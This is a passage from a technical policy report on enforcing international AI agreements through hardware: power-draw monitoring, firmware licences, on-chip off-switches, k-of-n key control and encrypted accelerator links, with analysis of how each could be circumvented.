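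Less detailed measurements may be enough at the rack. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in simulations, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, from two or more power readings a second. The method detects training's roughly once-a-second cycle of computing and waiting, so other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off. Operators have a legitimate reason to flatten this cycle, as Oracle does, because sudden swings in power use strain the electrical supply.

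Power is much weaker evidence of how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, an upper limit on the hidden work that a power record can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity:

β = min[ (*h*·Δ*r* + Δ*P*/*F*) / *c* , (1 − *h*)·*g* ]

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first term is the energy available for hidden work. It depends on the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation (Δ*r*) and in background power (Δ*P*), the machine's peak rate (*F*), and the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation (*c*). The second term is the time left over, multiplied by how much faster the hidden work's number format runs (*g*). On an A100, Δ*r* was 1.09 picojoules, Δ*P* was 41.2 watts, *F* was 312 trillion operations a second, *c* was 0.51 picojoules and *g* was 2. The worst case is β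 = 1.16, at *h* = 0.42, so the meter can't rule out that the machine performed more hidden operations than it could perform in its declared format if it did nothing else. This limit may be pessimistic, since a single schedule may not be able to reach every worst-case value at once, but in a test, hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

If the verifier reruns the declared work on trusted hardware, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if the hidden work also uses at least as much energy as the AI workloads that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and the accelerator's background power stays within the range for a chip already in use. But β stays near 1 unless the verifier knows the accelerator's clock speed and voltage during the original work, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for deployment. A module beside the last regulator could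 at least measure the voltage directly, which a meter on the rack's supply can't.

More detailed measurements also expose more of the operator's secrets. *Energon* (2025) reports identifying a model's family from power and temperature traces with 95 percent accuracy for language models and 91.25 percent for vision models. A module could limit the leak by analysing the trace internally and releasing only a signed result. The inspectors would then need another way to check that the detector still works, such as observing runs of known test workloads.

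## Controlling start-up and firmware with keys the module holds

An accelerator with power can't compute until it has loaded its firmware. A module could delay the loading or withhold something needed for it, such as a key. Unlike a power supply, firmware can also contain its own check, so a manufacturer could use it to make existing accelerators depend on a module's reply.

### From power-on to the first job

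The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators start. These generations include the H100 and the GB200. Some boards also carry an external root of trust, a small security chip next to the accelerator. It starts before the accelerator does, according to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...* The full sequence is:

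1. The external root of trust, if the board has one, starts up. It controls the flash memory that holds the accelerator's firmware, and it checks the signature on that firmware.
2. A security processor on the accelerator die starts from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. It checks the firmware from flash again and runs it.
3. The operator's driver, a program on the CPU, waits for this to finish. It then sends the security processor the location of another firmware file in the CPU's memory, with the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents), a public key and a signature.
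4. The security processor verifies this file and starts it.
5. The new firmware checks and launches the management firmware, which runs the chip from then on.

An outside module could intervene in several places. It could hold the accelerator's reset line so that step 2 never begins. It could sit between the accelerator and the flash memory and pass on the firmware only after checking it. Or the flash could contain encrypted firmware, with the module holding the key. On these accelerators, guarding the flash doesn't protect the files in steps 3 to 5, which come from the CPU's memory and which only the accelerator checks.

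Wherever the module stands, an unmodified accelerator needs only a released reset line and correctly signed firmware, whoever supplies them.

### What existing external roots of trust block

*A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) describes Titan, a security chip that Google designed for its own servers. Titan sits between a processor and its flash memory, so all start-up code has to pass through it. It also connects to the board's reset circuitry and can stop the machine at any time. The paper contrasts Titan with a trusted platform module (TPM), a common security chip that start-up code does not pass through. A machine can run without using its TPM until it needs a key from it.

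Titan needs very little from the processor it protects. Google tried it with Intel chipsets, management controllers and network cards, and it worked alongside their own start-up checks. The main drawback was speed, because Google had to slow down the flash connection to give Titan time to inspect the data. Network cards only just met the deadline for becoming detectable to the rest of the machine.

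But Google also designed its boards to work without Titan, in case the chip proved too slow or unreliable. McCune and Altherr no longer expected to need this fallback, but they still saw a use for making Titan removable, since buyers of open server designs could then install their own security chip. This option makes sense for an owner protecting its own machines, but not for a verification scheme, which has to restrain the owner.

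Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a similar chip, which also intercepts the host's access to firmware memory. Each Cerberus chip has a unique identity that Microsoft certifies, and a list of authorised firmware versions. It sends measurements of the machine's firmware to an attestation service, which determines whether the machine may join Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft can enforce this last check from outside the machine because it controls the network, but a rejected machine could still run somewhere else.

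NVIDIA's A100 gives the clearest evidence that an accelerator can work without an external root of trust. NVIDIA sold some A100 boards with an external chip, the CEC1712, in that role. When the chip ran short, NVIDIA began offering the A100 and five other models without it, as its *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains. These boards kept secure boot and rollback protection because the accelerator die has its own root of trust, but they lost firmware attestation, the ability to revoke old signing keys, and updates through the management network. Customers can mix both kinds of board when upgrading a server, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A100 PCIe 4.0 GPU*. However, a board built for the external chip might not start if someone simply removed the chip.

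| Device | What it blocks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | Start-up from unapproved firmware, and further operation once it asserts reset | The processor gets its firmware and reset signal through Titan |
| Cerberus | Unapproved firmware, and entry to Azure by machines that fail attestation | The host reads its firmware through Cerberus and needs to join Azure |
| NVIDIA's external root of trust | Unapproved firmware in the flash memory | The accelerator reads from that flash, and its own root of trust checks the firmware again |

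### A licence that runs out

A licence moves the decision to stop into the accelerator. Its firmware keeps an allowance of work and halts when the allowance reaches zero. In the version that uses a nonce, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The accelerator generates a nonce and puts it in a request with its device number.
2. The operator takes the request to the licensing authority. The accelerator doesn't need an internet connection, since the operator can carry the files on a physical drive.
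3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence containing the device number, the nonce and an allowance, such as a number of clock cycles.
4. The accelerator verifies the signature using the authority's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the device number and nonce match and that the allowance is reasonable.
5. It discards the nonce, so that the same licence can't work twice, and extends its allowance.
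6. Each clock cycle reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the accelerator stops computing and issues a new request.

A licence for *n* cycles on a chip running at *f* cycles per second lasts *n*/*f* seconds. The example licence in Petrie's 2024 design allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that is about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. Slowing the clock would make the licence last longer but would not increase the total work the accelerator could do under it.

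A verification module can take the authority's place for routine licence renewals. It would sign licences as long as the accelerator's work complied with the rules and the parties to the agreement kept renewing the module's permission to sign. If someone removed the module, the accelerator would use up its remaining allowance and stop.

Petrie treats the nonce as a fallback. In the main design, each licence has a serial number, and the accelerator accepts only a number higher than any it has used before. The authority can therefore issue licences in advance, and the data center doesn't have to send out a nonce each time. But the owner could save up unused licences and keep running the accelerator after the authority stopped issuing them. To limit this, the authority could demand attested proof that the accelerator had used its old licences before issuing more. Nonces make hoarding harder,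 provided the firmware also limits how much allowance can accumulate.

The design relies on three hardware features. Firmware verification and rollback protection keep the owner from loading firmware that lacks the licence check. Secure non-volatile memory preserves the record of used licences when the power is off, and the owner must not be able to reset it. This memory can also hold the device number, without which one licence could serve thousands of accelerators. The nonce version needs no record of old licences, so it suits a chip with little or no such memory.

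Petrie based the H100 estimate on a short passage in the chip's product brief, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as functions of the external CEC chip. Since rollback protection has to record the oldest permitted firmware version somewhere, Petrie inferred that the H100 must have secure memory. The passage doesn't show that this memory is on the accelerator die, but according to NVIDIA, the A100's die provides rollback protection without the external chip, so the H100's die probably does too.

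The amount of that memory still free matters more. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused one-time fuses, which nobody can reset after use. If each licence uses one fuse, daily licences would need about 1,825 fuses over five years, while three-month licences would need 20. In this design, restarting the accelerator also uses up a licence, because the unused allowance disappears when the power goes off. Existing chips therefore probably need nonces to support short licences.

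Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. The nearest precedent is the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some graphics cards in 2021. Licensing should be simpler than that limit, since the firmware doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. Accelerators already sold would need an update, which governments could require by law or make a condition of buying more chips. Owners could then use attestation to prove that they had installed the new firmware and blocked the old version.

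### How long the accelerator runs after someone removes the module

A check made only at start-up has no effect on an accelerator that is already running, and accelerators can run for a long time between restarts. Even if each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had forced a whole server of eight accelerators to restart, an average accelerator would have gone about 230 days between restarts. A state planning to leave an agreement could start all its accelerators with their modules attached, remove the modules and keep computing for months.

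Licences put a limit on this. The table assumes 100,000 accelerators working continuously, with no spare licences. A three-month licence lasts 90 days.

| Check | Longest run without the module | Average run if removal comes at a random time | Most work available to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up only | Until the next restart | Depends on restarts | No fixed limit |
| Daily licence | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.4 million accelerator-hours |
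| Three-month licence | 90 days | 45 days | 216 million accelerator-hours |

A state can choose to leave just after a renewal, so the plan should allow for its accelerators running for a full licence period. Those 54 days of training Llama 3 took about 20.7 million accelerator-hours. The departing state would get about 12 percent of that with daily licences, but more than ten times the Llama 3 total with three-month licences, enough to finish a large training run before the first accelerator stopped. Each spare licence would let an accelerator run for another full period.

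The accelerator's allowance can differ from the module's renewal period. Suppose the module issues one-hour licences and the authority renews the module daily, so the operator needs to reach the authority only once a day. Removing the module stops the accelerator within an hour. If the module stays in place but the authority refuses to renew it, the accelerator can run for up to 25 hours after the last renewal, because the module can issue a final licence just before its own authority expires.

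Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could always permit a basic set of safe actions, even after its licence expires, so that a mistaken failure to renew would do less damage. But the accelerator would then have to distinguish safe work from unsafe work, and Petrie's firmware is simple because it does not have to do that.

### Secret firmware needs to leak only once

Encrypting the firmware seems to make the module essential without requiring the accelerator to check for it. The module would supply the decryption key at each start-up, and without the key the accelerator would have no firmware it could run. Petrie and Aarne consider a version in which the key comes from the physical properties of the enclosure and tampering destroys the key. But one leak would unlock every device, and they point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could be the source.

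Encrypting the firmware differently for each accelerator would keep a stolen encrypted file from working on other chips. If someone leaked the unencrypted version, the encryption would help only if the accelerator also rejected unencrypted firmware, which is itself a form of accelerator-side cooperation. On Hopper and Blackwell, much of the firmware isn't secret from the operator anyway, because the operator's own driver supplies it.

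It's better to assume that everyone has the firmware. The licence protocol still works if the code is public, because an accelerator running genuine firmware needs a new signature each time, so copying old licences gains nothing. The signing key must stay secret, but it never has to leave the module or the authority. Public code would also let both sides examine the check.

### Faults can defeat a single check

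Secure boot relies on a circuit to check the firmware's signature correctly. Briefly disturbing that circuit's power supply can make it accept unsigned firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. To defend against it, chip designers often repeat important steps, in sequence or in parallel, and compare the results.

Repeating checks helps most when one disturbance can't affect all of them. Suppose an attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating one check, and each attempt takes ten seconds. The attacker would succeed after about 2.8 hours on average. If the attempt had to defeat two independent checks, the chance would be one in a million and the average time 116 days. If both checks shared a weakness, the second might add very little. A chip can also penalize failed attempts, for example by imposing a delay or discarding its remaining allowance.

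Checking licences more often doesn't by itself protect against altered firmware, because firmware that gets past secure boot can leave out all later licence checks. An attacker who defeats only a licence check gains less, since the accelerator will stop again when the allowance runs out. To detect altered firmware after start-up, something the firmware can't control would have to verify it again while it is running.

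Existing accelerators may not be ready for such an adversary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, notes that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attack. It also reports that Blackwell relies on a protected environment in the CPU to verify code, so the accelerator doesn't fully control the process. Petrie's follow-up paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, similarly warns that physical attacks could target single points of failure in the firmware design, and proposes spreading the licence check across thousands of circuits on the die instead.

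### The vendor's signing key can overrule everything

Even without a physical attack, the manufacturer or anyone who steals its signing key can release firmware that has no licence check. An employee could also secretly add a flaw to an official release. Rollback protection doesn't stop these releases, because it blocks only older versions.

The same key also undermines attempts to share control of the licences. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a single leaked key would not be enough. But the regulators' public keys are stored in the accelerator's firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Whoever controls the manufacturer's key can therefore replace the regulators' keys with others, so even a rule requiring five of seven governments to approve a licence would depend on one company.

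Attestation similarly depends on NVIDIA, which provides the certificates that identify its external roots of trust and doesn't support certificates from anyone else. A rival state would have to rely on NVIDIA to confirm that a report came from a genuine device. The reports could still be useful because, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, they include a hash of the firmware that started. An inspector could compare this hash with that of the version both sides had approved and notice an unexpected release.

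If someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, the manufacturer needs a way to make accelerators reject it. On the A100, only boards with the external chip can revoke a key, so the boards NVIDIA sold without that chip would still accept firmware signed with the stolen key.

Using an external root of trust to require a second party's approval would help while that device remained in place. McCune and Altherr argue for combining Titan with a chip vendor's own check because a corrupt insider at one organisation couldn't defeat both. For an agreement between states, the external device could accept only firmware that both blocs had approved. But if someone bypassed the device, the accelerator would again require only the vendor's signature, so lasting protection depends on changing the accelerator's own start-up check.

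### Proposals and legislation since 2024

Later proposals apply firmware licensing to international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a treaty partner could sign the licences and make renewal depend on reports of an accelerator's activity or location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a pause button, with a national regulator or treaty body setting computation quotas. These proposals discuss who would issue the licences more than how to persuade a manufacturer to sign the firmware.

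In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected kill switches, arguing that built-in controls would give hackers a single point to attack and damage trust in American technology. It mainly objected to controls that disable accelerators without the user's knowledge and consent. A licence that both states had agreed to and could inspect would differ in that respect. The objection to a single point of attack still applies, especially if one company's key can change the rules for every accelerator.

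US legislation has focused on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips, to prevent smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a provision that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. A related amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the government a year to require a mechanism that can detect illegal diversion.

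The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Yet Representative Bill Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress was then considering whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill. If the Act passes, manufacturers may have to develop some of the same components, such as protected keys and signed replies to outside requests. But an accelerator that reports its location would keep working after reporting the wrong one, unless the manufacturer also agreed to make it stop.

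## Building the licence check into the chip

The manufacturer can use its signing key to override any licence check in firmware, but nobody can update the circuits on a finished die, so even the manufacturer cannot override a check built into them. However, only new chips can have such a check, and they would arrive years after the manufacturer agrees to the change.

### The least a chip needs

An outside module can gate a chip only if the chip generates a nonce that the chip's holder can't predict or repeat, then verifies the module's signature on that nonce using a public key fixed in its circuits. An essential operation of the chip also has to depend on the result. If the check only produced a yes-or-no signal for the rest of the chip to read, an attacker could defeat it by overriding that one signal.

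A counter can then determine how long each reply stays valid. Ansari reports that the H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, and that a licence could cap those counts. This would be the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

The wiring between the chip and the module doesn't need protection, because if an operator alters a nonce or a reply in transit, the signature check fails.

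### Petrie's embedded off-switches

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes repeating a small circuit, called a security block, thousands of times across the die. Each block contains a random-number source, a public key wired into read-only memory, a signature checker, an allowance counter and a piece of logic that the chip needs for its ordinary work.

A ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates with slightly unpredictable timing, provides the randomness for a 128-bit nonce. The block verifies signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve method. Its allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. A licence raises the allowance as in Petrie's firmware design, but each operation, rather than each clock cycle, lowers it by one. At zero, the block stops performing its piece of essential logic. Petrie chose expiry over a shutdown command because nobody can reliably send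 a command to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

The essential logic can be very simple. One block might perform additions, while another sends data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. Designers can choose parts of the chip with timing slack, so that the block doesn't slow the rest down. Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the essential ones, so that anyone who tries to cut out the check risks breaking the logic too.

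With these blocks, an attacker has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip without damaging it, whereas one successful attack is usually enough against a computer system. If an attack on each block works independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attacks succeed is *pⁿ*. Even at *p* = 0.999, an attacker would defeat all 10,000 blocks on only about one chip in 22,000.

An attacker may not need to disable every block. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to circumvent them all, and in another that the attacker would have to disable a majority. A partly working accelerator can still be useful. Petrie and Aarne count 192 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic, on a Blackwell chip. If 10,000 blocks were spread evenly among them, each unit would have about 52. An attack that worked on 99 percent of blocks would almost never free a whole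 chip, but it would fully free about 59 percent of the units. Designers should therefore also put blocks on parts that every unit shares, such as the paths to memory.

The calculation assumes, too, that blocks fail independently. A mistake in the common design could open all of them at once, as could a stolen signing key. Petrie's main defences against attacks on the chip itself are as follows:

| Class of attack | Property the design needs |
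|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | Nonces that never repeat |
| Running work only on ungated parts of the chip | Several blocks on every computing and data path |
| Disturbing a circuit while it checks a licence | Blocks that check at random times and reset their allowance if they detect a disturbance |
| Physically editing the circuits | Thousands of blocks, with features smaller than most common editing tools can resolve |
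| Adding a flaw before manufacture | Audits of the final design, and imaging of a random sample of finished chips |

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret non-state project, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. The paper's more ambitious goal is to stop a state that has physical access to the chips and may have helped to make them. An agreement between states would normally have to deal with this kind of adversary.

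### Checking the numbers

The smallest published ECDSA circuit that Petrie cites has about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would then need

40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. This seems a fair estimate of the main cost, although it leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences across the chip. Petrie also expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout.

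The paper's estimate of the chance that a nonce repeats contains an arithmetic error. A footnote multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years of 365 days, and gives the total as 36 × 10¹² licences. The correct total is 3.65 × 10¹², and the printed one would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. Dividing the printed total by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches an old licence. With 1,000 blocks the chance is about 10⁻²⁶, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion. A biased random-number source is a much more realistic danger than a chance repeat, and Petrie suggests combining several sources.

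Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces at each licence renewal, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes. At that size, 100,000 accelerators would send 16 gigabytes of random-looking data out of the data center at each renewal. An operator who wants to keep model weights secret would have good reason to object, since someone could disguise stolen data as nonces.

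A verification module in the same tray would avoid this, because the nonces would travel only as far as the module. It would also speed up restarts. After losing power, an accelerator needs 10,000 new licences before it can resume work. A module that signed 1,000 a second could supply them in ten seconds, while a distant authority might take hours or days.

### From paper to silicon

No one appears to have built Petrie's design, even as a test chip with a few of the blocks. The closest working example comes from research on logic locking, which protects chip designers from factories that might copy their work. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* describes a processor, designed at the university and manufactured in Singapore, that hangs until someone loads a secret key into its memory.

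That chip shows that a manufacturer can make ordinary logic depend on a key. But its key never changes, so anyone who copies it can use the chip indefinitely. A test of Petrie's idea would need fresh nonces, expiring allowances, and enough blocks to show whether they slow the chip or make it less reliable. It would also need a team of attackers with laboratory equipment, because the argument for the design depends on how hard the blocks are to defeat.

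### Fixed keys and the choice of algorithm

Wiring the public key into the chip keeps both the operator and the manufacturer from replacing it later. It also leaves no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. But nobody can revoke the key, so if someone steals the matching private key, every chip with that public key will accept forged licences for the rest of its life. If someone destroys all copies of the private key, those chips stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, specialised key-storage devices and different keys for different batches of chips.

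If attached modules signed licences directly, they would all need the same private key, because chips made from the same design carry the same public key. Opening one module would then expose that private key. A block on the chip could instead check two signatures, the authority's signature on the module's own public key and the module's signature on the nonce. Only the authority would then need to hold the shared private key.

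The signature algorithm, like the key, is permanent. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ECDSA, so Petrie wants some blocks to use quantum-resistant signatures. Most of those algorithms are newer, so experts have had less time to find their weaknesses.

Confidence in a signature scheme can disappear quickly. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, had survived two years of expert review when one researcher and the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the work needed to recover a private key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026), which they could do because nobody had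 deployed it. A manufacturer that had hard-wired HAWK into a million accelerators would have had to replace them or accept the weakness.

The attack doesn't affect other candidates, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Still, an accelerator may stay in use for five years or more, and AI models are getting better at finding such flaws. This strengthens Petrie's argument for putting several algorithms on each chip. If each algorithm controls its own blocks, breaking one algorithm unlocks only part of the chip. Quantum-resistant signatures generally need larger circuits than ECDSA, so a mixed design would probably take up more than 0.5 percent of the die.

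Some blocks could work without public-key signatures. Petrie describes one kind that shares a secret 256-bit key with the authority and uses AES, the standard encryption algorithm. The drawback of this design is that the secret key has to be on the chip, so each block needs a different one. Anthropic's model also improved an attack on AES, but only against a version weakened to seven of its ten rounds.

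Another kind of licence check uses no cryptographic algorithm. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in each block and gives a copy to the authority. For each monthly licence, the block requires 50 of those bits, chosen by a nonce. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year. This protection is weak compared with a good signature, but no advance in mathematics would make the missing bits easier to guess.

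### A lock is also a means of sabotage

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over concerns that its H20 chips could allow remote tracking and shutdown, Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that, according to American AI experts, NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for remote shutdown.

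NVIDIA denied this the following week in a statement against kill switches, published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, built so that the government could read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence because the government had access. NVIDIA has since accepted some controls on where its chips go, through location checks that don't stop the chips from working. In December 2026 it announced that certain overseas cloud providers would have to verify their chips' locations, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

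NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, but the danger is real. Whoever controls the licences for Petrie's blocks can stop a country's accelerators by not signing new ones, without sending a shutdown command. A government could do this at the start of a war, or threaten it during a trade dispute. Even if the country had agreed to the lock in advance, it would still lose the use of its data centers.

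Having thousands of blocks makes sabotage easier, because one faulty part can spoil the whole computation. A saboteur may need to stop only a few blocks, while a thief has to free most of them. More blocks also make accidental failure more likely. If one block in a million jammed in the locked position each year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1 percent chance of failing that year. Using several algorithms adds to the risk, because losing the keys for any one of them could disable the chip.

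### Approval by k of n parties

The main reply to the sabotage objection is to divide control of the licences. Under *k-of-n approval*, each of *n* parties holds its own key, and the chip accepts a licence that any *k* of them have signed. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that does this for firmware updates. It ignores signatures from unknown parties and counts each party only once, so that one party can't approve an update alone by signing it *k* times. It accepts the update when it has found *k* valid signatures.

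Forging a licence then requires *k* stolen keys. Stopping the chips requires *n* − *k* + 1 parties to refuse, or that many keys to be destroyed. These two numbers add to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of parties, making forgery harder makes sabotage easier.

| Rule | Signatures needed to keep a chip running | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

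Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an accelerator would stop only if all of them refused to license it. This largely answers the sabotage objection, but the lock would then work only against thieves and smugglers, because a major state that broke the agreement could keep licensing its own accelerators.

A 3-of-5 signature rule works as a compromise only if the signatories decide independently, but Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. If three of the five signatories belong to one alliance, that alliance can keep its own accelerators running and shut down everyone else's.

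Similar problems affect changes to the rules that the module enforces. If a majority vote is enough to change them, other states could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto. But if the current rules expire and one state blocks their replacement, every device locks, so that state could use its veto to extract concessions. The danger is greatest if that state has secretly freed its own accelerators from the module.

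To avoid this, they propose letting a smaller number of parties extend the existing rules. A state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for some of its own data centers. The devices there could not detect that newer rules existed. Attestation would reveal the old rules on accelerators that report, but a state could claim that others had been lost in transit. Signing devices that number every signature might prevent conflicting approvals, though the details still need research.

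Vetoes and refused licences would also do less damage if devices always permitted some basic work. Aarne and Petrie suggest this could cover small clusters or work the parties have already approved, but they consider it very difficult for early devices.

Dividing the keys protects only against misuse of the known lock. A manufacturer could still add a hidden switch that one government controls and can use without a licence. If 1 percent of chips were altered, inspectors who imaged 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip in their sample. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million. If every chip had the switch, any sample would contain it, but inspectors would still have to recognise it among 80 billion transistors.

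*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks from design to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral authorities carry out the verification. Rival states would then again need a third party that both trust, at least while the chips are being made.

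## Encrypting the links between accelerators

A gate on the links between accelerators is milder than a licence check, which stops an accelerator altogether. An accelerator whose links are blocked can still do small jobs by itself, but it can't join the thousands of others that a frontier training run needs.

Meta's Llama 3 shows why such a run depends on links. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 810 GB, while an accelerator in a GB200 rack has at most 186 GB of memory. Storing the parameters alone would take five accelerators, and training needs several times as much space for its working data. So developers spread each copy of the model over many accelerators, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another. They also train many copies at once on different data. After each step, the copies average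 their gradients, which indicate how to adjust the parameters to better fit each copy's data. An accelerator that can't take part in these exchanges contributes nothing to the run.

If accelerators accept only encrypted messages, whoever distributes the keys decides which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest using this control to cap the number of accelerators in a training run. The encryption would also include authentication, which lets a recipient detect forged or altered messages. Modules could then rely on one another's reports about a shared job, such as how many operations each accelerator has performed. Encryption also benefits operators by keeping eavesdroppers from copying model weights.

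### Where an interlock can sit

All of an accelerator's data must pass through its interlock, so the interlock can read, record, encrypt or block that traffic. Petrie and Aarne point out that the interlock's designers need to know little about the chip's internals and can therefore adapt it more easily to a new chip. But the interlock has to keep up with the link's speed, so a faster generation of accelerators may need a new interlock, whereas a passive sensor could stay the same. A simpler interlock could read the data from a buffer and leave the encryption to other hardware, but it could only observe the traffic unless it controlled the keys.

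The speeds in this table are those of the H100.

| Position | What it can control | Speed required | Who has to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator die | Potentially all traffic, including memory and scale-up links | 900 GB/s for scale-up links, 3,000 GB/s for memory | The accelerator's manufacturer, in a new chip |
| On a separate piece of silicon beside the die | Any links that the designer routes through it | 900 GB/s for scale-up links | The accelerator's manufacturer, in a new package |
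| In the high-bandwidth memory | What the accelerator stores and reads back | 3,000 GB/s, divided among the memory stacks | The memory maker, with the accelerator's manufacturer |
| In the network card | Traffic on the scale-out network | 128 GB/s | An outside developer, if the operator agrees |

Positions close to the die offer the most control, but space there is scarce because moving the memory farther away would slow it down. An interlock in the memory would have access to the model itself, but each memory stack holds only part of the data.

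Modern network cards, which Petrie and Aarne favour for the interlock, already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon's Nitro cards, for example, form a security boundary between customers who share a machine. However, the largest cloud companies have their own hardware for managing and encrypting their networks, and replacing it would be expensive.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

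In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each accelerator has a module with its own private key and a matching public key. The modules set up a job as follows:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique identity for each device.
2. Each module reads this plan and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
3. The module obtains their public keys. In the stricter version, it asks an outside authority, which can refuse. If the authority approves, it returns a certificate and the keys, and it can limit the bandwidth or duration of the connection. In the looser version, the module looks up the keys in a local table and needs no permission.
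4. The module generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key with its own private key. It can also check the sender's certificate.
7. The recipient loads the session key into the circuit that decrypts its incoming data.

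For example, an operator might ask to use four accelerators, A, B, C and D, for one job, where each accelerator has a module. The agreement allows only three, so the authority approves A, B and C.

| Sender | Session key | Devices that receive the key |
|---|---|---|
| A | *K*<sub>A</sub> | B and C |
| B | *K*<sub>B</sub> | A and C |
| C | *K*<sub>C</sub> | A and B |
| D | *K*<sub>D</sub> | None |

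If the operator connects D to the network anyway, D receives the others' messages but can't decrypt them. The others reject anything D sends because they have never loaded its key. D can still run jobs by itself.

If the authority approved links one pair at a time, accelerators could get around the limit on cluster size. Suppose the limit is two accelerators, and the authority approves a link between A and B for one job and a link between B and C for another. B could then pass data between A and C, so all three could work together. To prevent this, the authority should count every device that data can reach through any chain of approved links. Approvals also need to expire, when the modules would delete their session keys and so break up the cluster.

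Each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients because AI training often sends the same data to many devices. If 16,000 accelerators all communicated with one another, they would need 16,000 session keys, compared with about 128 million if every pair had its own. Each module would still have to encrypt its key for 15,999 recipients, although a central approval service could reduce this work.

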